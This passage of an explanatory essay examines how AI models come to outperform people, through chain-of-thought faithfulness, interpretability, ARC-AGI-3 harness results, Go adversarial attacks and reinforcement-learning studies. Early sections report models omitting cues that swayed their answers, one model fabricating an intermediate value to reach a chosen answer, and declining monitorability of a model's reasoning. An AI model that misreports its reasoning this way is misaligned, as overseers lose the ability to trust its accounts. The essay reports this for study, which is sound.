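| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| The user doubts the answer and asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The reasoning models mentioned a cue's influence much more often than the ordinary ones did, but for most cues they still left it out more than half the time. Some of these omissions may be accurate, because models also changed 1% to 5% of their answers without any cue, while the cues changed about 10% to 30%. If a cue changed 10% of answers and 5% would have changed anyway, up to half of the switches might have had nothing to do with the cue.

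Chua and Evans suspect that the way developers trained ordinary models makes them less likely to mention cues. Rewarding answers that people like can favour a tidy justification over an honest one. They had no access to the developers' reward systems, so they asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses. It strongly preferred those that left out the cue, which they call indirect evidence.

An experiment with six kinds of hint found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with the same kinds of hint, using 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. These models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

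These percentages also depend on how researchers judge the text. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Agreement between classifiers fell as low as 0.06 for hints that appeal to the user's opinion, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

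In a separate keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation may be that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. A keyword search may also count any mention of a hint, even one with no acknowledgement that the hint influenced the answer.

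A chain of thought can mislead even if it looks like a complete derivation. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the model started from a target answer and worked backwards, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Someone reading the text in order would think the calculation had produced the answer.

Some researchers whom Young cites argue that even an incomplete chain of thought can be useful for monitoring, since it may reveal dangerous behaviour. That is reasonable, but to explain how a model outperformed people, a developer needs the steps that made the difference. The researchers in the hint experiments knew what to look for because they had planted the hints, whereas nobody knows in advance which influence might be missing from the chain of thought behind a real result.

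Another approach is to have the model write a program that a computer then runs. Because the program itself produces the answer and people can read it, some of the records from systems like AlphaEvolve are easier to understand than a bare answer would be. But reading the program doesn't show how the model thought of it.

Developers may also have less reasoning text to read in future. According to The Stack, OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought compared with earlier models. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it did not intend the model to write out its reasoning less often.

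### How much interpretability can explain

Interpretability researchers examine a model's activations so that they don't have to rely on the model's own account. The addition example shows how well this can work, but Lindsey and colleagues chose it because their method had worked on it. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

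Some of what the method misses comes from the replacement model, which doesn't reproduce the original exactly. The researchers add terms to make up the difference, but they can't interpret those terms. They also copy the attention layers' behaviour from the original model without explaining it. When the model wrote rhyming poems, the researchers found signs in about half of them that it had chosen a rhyme before starting the line. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the plan.

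A successful trace can also reveal more than one explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one path went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that the intermediate step affected the answer. But a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model both reasoned and relied on a stored association.

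A newer method looks for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. Anthropic researchers describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work for general readers. The researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reproduced the key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

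The method starts by asking how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's output. The answer depends on the text, so the researchers average it over 1,000 prompts:

J = E[∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)].

Here h(layer) stands for the activations at the chosen layer, h(final) for those at the last layer, at the same or a later position in the text, and E for the average. Multiplying a layer's activations by J estimates which words those activations generally make the model more likely to write, now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and it produces a ranked list of words.

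In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither word. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced that concept with "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

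The concepts that the lens can find account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations at any layer. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model's ability they explain. When the researchers suppressed these concepts, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The concepts seem to matter most when a model has to combine several steps, while much of its other processing happens outside them.

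That other processing can affect the answer without appearing in the lens. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, and the model correctly continued with "unacceptable". The word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked which part of speech came next. Otherwise, the model was using a grammatical fact that it was not ready to report at that moment.

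The lens mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is noisy and mostly unreadable. If a model outperforms people by picking up a subtle pattern in its early layers, the lens may miss it.

In an example closer to expert work, the lens showed the model identifying a protein's function from its amino acid sequence. This is evidence of what the model had concluded, but it doesn't show which parts of the sequence led to that conclusion. A developer would need to know that to explain how the model beat a biologist at this task.

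### Whether the general causes are enough

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei treats this lack of understanding as a serious problem and calls it "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in Reece, 2025). Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops models and does much of the interpretability research. He hopes for something like a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

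Arguably, the general causes are known and only the details are missing. Models learn from more text than anyone could read, practise on tasks that can be checked automatically, and can make many attempts. Developers can change these conditions and see what happens. In the persuasion experiments, researchers removed the models' lead over human debaters by limiting the length and speed of the models' replies. This explains the lead, even though nobody traced how the models chose their arguments.

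"It learned from a huge amount of text" works well as an explanation of a model's overall performance. A developer who wants to know whether more code in the training data will improve programming scores may not need to trace a single feature inside the model. The explanation works less well for individual results, because it applies equally to a model that remembered a solution and one that worked it out, and the two may perform very differently on the next problem.

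Lindsey and colleagues compare models to living things, which are extremely complicated even though the basic principles of evolution are simple. A biologist can know that natural selection favoured good eyesight without knowing how the eye works or which injuries would damage it. Similarly, a developer may know why training produced an ability without knowing how the ability works or when it will fail. How much this gap matters depends on what the developer needs to predict.

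Amodei's historical claim is harder to defend as it stands. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, points out that physicists have long used some Monte Carlo simulations that nobody could follow in practice. These simulations estimate a result from a very large number of random trials. But a programmer wrote the rules for each trial, whereas a language model's rules came out of training, so there is more to explain in the model's case.

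### What "opaque" means

Philosophers often call systems like these opaque, because even computer scientists struggle to understand why a system gives a certain output for a certain input, and why some models perform so well on new data. Beisbart's article in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* treats "opaque" as another word for a "black box". A complete trace of one answer would explain that output but might do little to explain why the model performs well on new data.

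The most widely cited definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if they do not know everything about it that is relevant to what they want to know. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible ever to know all of this. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, a time and a purpose. A model may be opaque to its users but less so to its developers, or become less opaque when someone invents a better tool for studying it.

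Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, treats a process as opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't follow its steps soon enough to be of use. To illustrate, a model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token, and a person who checked one of these every second would need more than 6,000 years. Schliesser adds that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps as they happen, and that the model has no insight into them either.

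Even checking all the arithmetic would not be enough to explain how a model succeeds. Someone who verified every multiplication the model performed while adding 36 and 59 would know that the computer had made no mistakes, but might still not notice the two paths the model used to reach the answer. Explaining the mechanism requires finding patterns in the arithmetic, and a person can't find those just by having access to all the numbers.

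Under these definitions, a developer may also be able to explain one thing about a result and not another. A complete log shows whether the model had more attempts than the people it competed against, so the process is transparent in that respect, but the log may be of little use in explaining how the model recognised the winning solution.

### People who cannot explain their skills

Many skilled people can't explain what they do either. A native speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing the rule, and a chess player may see a good move before finding reasons for it. Schliesser notes that human minds are often opaque to other people, and in part to themselves. So it may seem unfair to complain that a model can't explain how it succeeds.

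If people can rely on experts who can't fully explain themselves, the lack of an explanation is not enough reason to reject a model's answers. Beisbart makes a similar point about AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Checks against data indicate that a high fraction of its predictions are very accurate, so it seems fair to believe the next one even if nobody knows how the system produced it.

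Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists can't trust an AI system the way they trust colleagues, even if it has a good record. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, but they can hold those colleagues accountable, whereas an AI system is not an agent that can answer for its mistakes. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, argues that this need not be a problem for science. Scientists could plausibly take responsibility for an AI tool as they do for other equipment, by testing it on known cases and answering for the decision to use it.

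A model's success is harder to explain than a person's because people know a lot about the limits of other people. If a student gets top marks in an exam, the examiner can be confident, without asking, that the student has not read most of the public web or made 10,000 attempts in an afternoon. Either could be true of a model, and developers can't settle the question from the model's own account. They may therefore be unable to choose between explanations, and expecting models to understand themselves better than people do would not solve this problem.

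In other ways, models are easier to study than people. A developer can save every activation, change one feature or one word of the question, and run the same problem thousands of times without the model remembering earlier runs. Nobody can copy a chess player's brain, remove one idea and replay the same game.

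## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Researchers can choose between some of the explanations without tracing a model's calculations, by running the model again under different conditions and checking whether it still outperforms people. They disagree about whether models keep their lead on new problems, whether they keep it when models and people get the same number of attempts, and how far training has replaced the trial and error that older systems relied on.

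### Puzzles that models had practised

New problems rule out memorised answers, but a model may still know that type of problem very well. François Chollet published the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to address this. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples, so stored methods should help little.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, believes that models have learned this kind of puzzle anyway. Gemini 3 was working from numbers alone, and the prompt did not name the test, but the colours the model named matched ARC's own colour codes. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation treats this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

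A high score on the earlier ARC tests may come from practice on very similar puzzles, even if the private test puzzles never leaked. A developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, and keep the solutions that pass a check, then train on millions of those solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

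ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses small video games instead of puzzles. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green meaning "go". They published 25 games, kept 110 private, and deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

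The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, it compares the model's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)².

The foundation set h to the median number of actions used by the people who finished a level. If h is 10, a model that needs 20 actions scores 25%. Testers stop a model once it has used five times h, at which point finishing the level would earn it only about 4%.

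Later levels count for more because they combine what the player has learned earlier. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores

(1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%.

The overall score is the average across all the games. Under these rules, a model gains very little from trying every action. The foundation also rejected games that were too easy to win by luck. A player making random moves was supposed to beat a level at most once in 10,000 tries, although some easy opening levels were exceptions.

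The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people can finish each one. It tested each game on ten members of the public and kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. A typical person would not finish all the games, and OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones.

Frontier models did far worse at first. On the 55 private games the foundation uses to test them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in March, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%. The foundation argued that a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge in a way that human reasoning does not. It thought models could do well in a field if they had learned enough about it in training and developers could check their answers exactly.

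On that view, broad knowledge and practice explain most of the models' wins, so their lead should disappear when neither helps. The March scores fit that prediction, but they would also fit a test that made it hard for models to remember what they had learned during a game.

### What the model was allowed to remember

OpenAI argued for the second explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the private games, although the company says the model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI examined its attempts at the games and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and short notes, but not to the plans behind them.

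The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so about 42 pictures would reach that limit. A later level can take 50 actions or more, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning between actions, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

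ARC Prize replied that a standard harness without any company's special settings makes the comparison between models fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness did not limit every model equally. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the official harness, which the ARC Prize team attributed to stronger reasoning. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, and sometimes translated a game into algebra.

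In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
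|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large difference.

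The better score for comparing models with people depends on the purpose of the comparison. People remember their plans without writing them down, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions of the human test. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. It also tests whether a model can decide what to record, which ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do.

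Other models have since caught up. In late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list gives no harness for these scores, but it also has GPT-6 at 99.95%, so the highest scores probably come from the companies' own memory settings.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores rule out

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Neither memorised answers nor trying everything easily explains this, because the games were private and trying everything takes many actions. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understood how a game worked, it usually needed about as many actions as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when they solved a game.

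The human players were members of the public who had never seen the game and had one attempt at it. Astra beat the median player among those who finished each level. The result does not show that it is better than the best players or experienced puzzle-game players.

Practice on similar games could still explain the scores. Developers had public examples, and the foundation had warned that someone could train a model on large numbers of imitations. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data to check. If practice explains the scores, they should be lower on games that have a different format but are no harder for people.

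A similar test has already shown that hand-made help does not work on every game. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for Claude Opus 4.6 while looking at only a few of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The model could evidently play some of these games once people had supplied a suitable strategy.

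### Games with rules that defy common sense

To test learning, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text-based games for *Learn2Play Bench*, with hidden rules that are unfamiliar or contradict common sense. In one game, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard has no effect. A model that relies on its training data about offices will do badly until it learns what the game rewards.

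Each agent played a game five times, or ten times if it was one of the five hardest. It could use what it had learned in earlier rounds, but its weights stayed the same. The researchers repeated this three times from scratch, and between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface. The table gives scores on a common scale:

| Player | Best round | Average round | Gain from first rounds to last |
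|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| Best three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

(OpenCode and Claude Code are harnesses that give a model files and other tools to work with.)

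The best students reached higher peak scores than any agent, but this is weak evidence that people still learn better from experience, because Li and colleagues chose those students after seeing the scores and could choose a different student for each game. The best of 25 results from a normal distribution is on average almost two standard deviations above the mean. The agents' scores are averages over three trials, so a typical student probably did much worse than the best agents. Those agents also had a higher average across all rounds.

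This is therefore close to the super-strong grade, which compares a model with the best person on each question. The agents fell slightly short by that standard. A player's peak performance matters more when one excellent strategy is enough than when someone needs good results every time.

One control tested whether repeated attempts alone could explain the gains. When Li and colleagues erased Claude Opus 5's memory between rounds, its scores fell slightly, by 5.1 points from the first rounds to the last. When its prompt included the full record of earlier rounds, its scores rose by 11.4 points. Both versions made the same number of attempts, so the gains came from using experience from earlier rounds.

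The researchers also changed the characters, objects or layout between rounds while keeping the underlying rule. An agent that has only remembered a successful move should do badly after these changes, while one that has understood the rule should keep improving. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per round fell from 4.90 points to 2.23. Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51, and in one game the model applied a rule learned from earlier bosses to new ones. Weaker agents sometimes kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

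People and agents also failed in different ways. After a bad round, the three best students set a new personal record in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents were more likely to repeat a strategy that partly worked. Agents outscored the students in games that required long sequences of actions or exact calculation, and in one of these games, some students stopped testing their ideas. Li and colleagues suggest that the effort required may partly explain the students' lower scores there.

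Astra's results on these games suggest that its success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't carry over completely to other unfamiliar games. But the harness also affects scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's best-round score was 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, so Astra might also have done better in Codex. A fairer test would use games written after the models were trained, present them in several formats, run every model in its best harness, and set a human baseline before anyone sees the scores.

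### Go programs that lose to amateurs

An opponent can also search for situations that a model handles badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that is stronger than any human player and so had reached at least the strong grade. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at full strength.

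Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then capturing the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat top programs without a computer's help.

KataGo learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself, and such rings were presumably rare in them. Its strength was real, but it depended on positions resembling those it had practised. A human professional would see that the ring was in danger. The attack is therefore evidence that practice explains KataGo's strength, and evidence against the idea that it fully understood the game.

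*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this is an ordinary weakness that more training would fix. It examined versions of KataGo trained on examples of the attack, a version trained against a series of new attackers, and a program with a different network design. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still beat every one of them.

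The attacks show that a program can beat every person in normal play and still lose to an amateur in positions it has rarely practised. People may have similar undiscovered blind spots, but they can't be tested the same way, because nobody can train a program on millions of games against a frozen copy of a Go professional.

### Giving everyone the same number of attempts

A model may keep its lead on new problems only because it makes more attempts, as agents did during the first two hours of RE-Bench. ARC-AGI-3 limits this advantage by counting actions. It does not count what happens inside the model between actions, so a model could in principle try out many moves in its reasoning before making one.

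Astra also cost far more than the human testers. Its 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra therefore outperformed the human baseline for an equal number of actions, but not at equal cost. Extra reasoning can't account for most of Astra's score, though, because it still reached 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none.

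Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to a model. If it adds new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original, or base, model can't solve in any realistic number of attempts. If it only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up when given enough attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. This happened in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

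An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model far better at the easy one but removes its small chance of solving the hard one:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the easy problem | 60% | 95% |
| Success rate on the hard problem | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 30.5% | 47.5% |
| Average pass@4 | 50.7% | 50.0% |
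| Average pass@256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer. The base model overtakes it at the fourth attempt because it still has some chance of solving the hard problem.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave a fairly high probability to the solutions their trained versions wrote. They concluded that this kind of training mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions let it solve problems that its base model could not.

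### Replies to Yue and colleagues

One objection is that a base model may get the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess at random, but they can still reach the right number through a faulty derivation.

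Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read some of the solutions to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, they found at least one valid derivation. The base models also caught up in programming, where it is much harder to pass a set of tests by guessing.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. By this measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems even with 1,024 attempts. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how well that model could recognise valid reasoning.

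Others argue that Yue and colleagues tested models whose reinforcement learning had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original had failed at every attempt, and the gains were largest where the original had been weakest. However, the original had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions, so it was not a base model in the usual sense.

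Yuksekgonul and colleagues' model set records after training on a single problem. This suggests the same conclusion, although better starting points may account for part of the model's gains.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If a base model would find a solution once in ten million attempts, it can technically solve the problem, but few people would call that an ability. If training raises the rate to one in ten, the improvement matters to users whether or not anyone calls the result new.

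It is also impossible to prove that a base model could never solve a problem. If it fails 10,000 times in a row, we can only say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about three in 10,000. A useful experiment would therefore train the same base model for different lengths of time, test every version on newly written problems, and check the reasoning as well as the answers. If the base model needs more and more attempts to match the versions trained for longer, the dispute over whether their ability is "new" will matter less and less.

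None of these experiments used a frontier model. Developers seldom release the base versions of their best models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the systems that outperform human experts. The available evidence suggests that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly make known solutions more reliable, and that longer and broader training can sometimes do more.

### From thousands of programs to one answer

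The ARC tests also show how much trial and error models have needed at different times. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The system ran every program on the puzzle's worked examples and kept those that reproduced them. It then submitted the answers that most of the remaining programs agreed on, and solved about half of the public test puzzles.

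GPT-4o would have solved few of these puzzles by answering directly. The result therefore depended heavily on repeated attempts and on the worked examples, which served as a verifier. It also partly reflects Greenblatt's own skill, since he wrote detailed prompts for the model.

OpenAI's o3 needed fewer attempts later that year. In ARC Prize's December 2024 tests, it scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Several models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which allows two answers per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles and solved every one between them. The best models now seem to be about as good as a careful person on these puzzles, although the models and the people did not work on exactly the same set.

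Reasoning models still rely partly on search. A model can propose a rule, test it on the examples and reject it within one chain of thought, so evaluators may count dozens of small attempts as one. The models have also practised on similar puzzles, which means part of the trial and error took place during training.

Approaches to ARC-AGI-3 changed in a similar way in about a year. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, the two best entries tried as many actions as they could to find a winning sequence. The winner used a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Astra planned several actions ahead and mostly avoided that kind of exploration. It planned from short notes on where things were and how they interacted, which it wrote in a code-like notation it had made up for the game.

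### Chess without looking ahead

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can switch off the search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a program that plays without it (*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, 2024).

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position from 10 million human games. It then trained a network with 270 million parameters on the resulting examples, about 15 billion in total, to predict Stockfish's estimates. To choose a move, the network rates each legal option once and picks the best, without considering the opponent's replies.

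The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. Like the models trained on weak players' games, it can't have relied on remembered positions alone. It had evidently learned patterns that let it judge a position quickly, much as strong players do when they have little time.

The rating is a limited measure of the network's strength. Fast games put people at a disadvantage, and the network's rating against other programs was only about 2,300. It also remained weaker than Stockfish, whose judgements it had learned to imitate. Looking ahead still helps in positions where one unusual move changes the outcome.

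The experiment also shows why the number of attempts at test time can be misleading. The network doesn't search, but Stockfish searched billions of times to produce its training data. An evaluator who counted only the calculations made during a game would conclude that the network wins by skill alone, and would miss far more trial and error than any person goes through in a career.

### Predicting results before running a program

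Agents that do machine-learning research face a similar choice between running a program and predicting its result. Running one program can take up to nine hours. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could predict which of two programs would do better without running them.

One study formed 18,438 pairs from 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 tasks. For each pair, a model was given a description of the task, a short report on the data and both programs, and had to pick the better program without running anything. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1, since superseded, 58.8%. Guessing would give 50%, and always choosing the more complex program gave 50.8%.

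The researchers then changed what the model could see. With only the task description and the programs, the model was right 56.7% of the time. Adding a written report on the data raised this to 61.3%, while adding a report on unrelated data gave 56.8%. The improvement therefore came from information about the data rather than from a longer prompt. Some of the model's success must still have come from general knowledge of which methods tend to work.

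An accuracy of 61.5% is useful but modest. If an agent writes ten pairs of programs and runs only the predicted winner of each, it halves the number of runs and keeps the better program in about six pairs, compared with five if it chose at random. When the model ranked a larger group of programs, it put the best one first only 31.1% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues built an agent that makes such predictions first and then runs the programs it considers promising. They report that it considered 3.2 times as many candidates, reached good solutions six times as fast and did 6% better than an agent that relied on running everything. Prediction made the search faster, but the agent still needed real runs to check its predictions. The study had no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would predict the results better.

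To find out how much a system still depends on search, researchers would have to vary search and training separately. They could give models with different amounts of training one, ten and a thousand attempts, and plot the scores. The more a system relies on search, the more its score will fall when it gets only one attempt. Astra lost little when ARC Prize turned off its reasoning but let it keep its memory, as expected of a system that has learned to do without search.

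### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can make the same four changes to almost any comparison between people and models. The disputes above concern two of them, using new problems and allowing equal numbers of attempts. Researchers can also remove a cue they suspect the model uses, as they did with the chest X-rays, or teach people the model's method, as they did with AlphaZero's chess ideas.

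Several explanations can be true of one result, so a lead may shrink under more than one change without disappearing under any of them. The predictions below assume that one explanation accounts for the whole lead:

| Explanation | Problems are new | Attempts are equal | A suspected cue is removed | People are taught the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison favours the model | The lead stays until the conditions are fair | It shrinks only if extra attempts were the unfair part | It shrinks if the cue was a flaw in the test | It shrinks if the people were poorly prepared |
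| Speed and repeated attempts | It stays if a good check exists | It disappears | It stays | It stays, because people lack time rather than a method |
| Memorised answers | It disappears | It stays | It disappears if the cue triggers recall, such as familiar wording | It shrinks, because people can now work out the answers |
| Broad knowledge | It stays where known methods apply and shrinks elsewhere | It stays | It changes little | It shrinks on the topics taught |
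| Learning from many people | It stays on similar problems | It stays | It changes little | It shrinks, but people still make individual mistakes |
| Learning from practice | It stays near the practised tasks and shrinks further away | It stays, though the base model may catch up with many attempts | It changes little | It shrinks if people can practise too |
| A computation nobody has described | It stays if the signal is real and disappears if it was an accident of the data | It stays | It shrinks if the researchers have found the right cue | It shrinks if people can understand and use the method |
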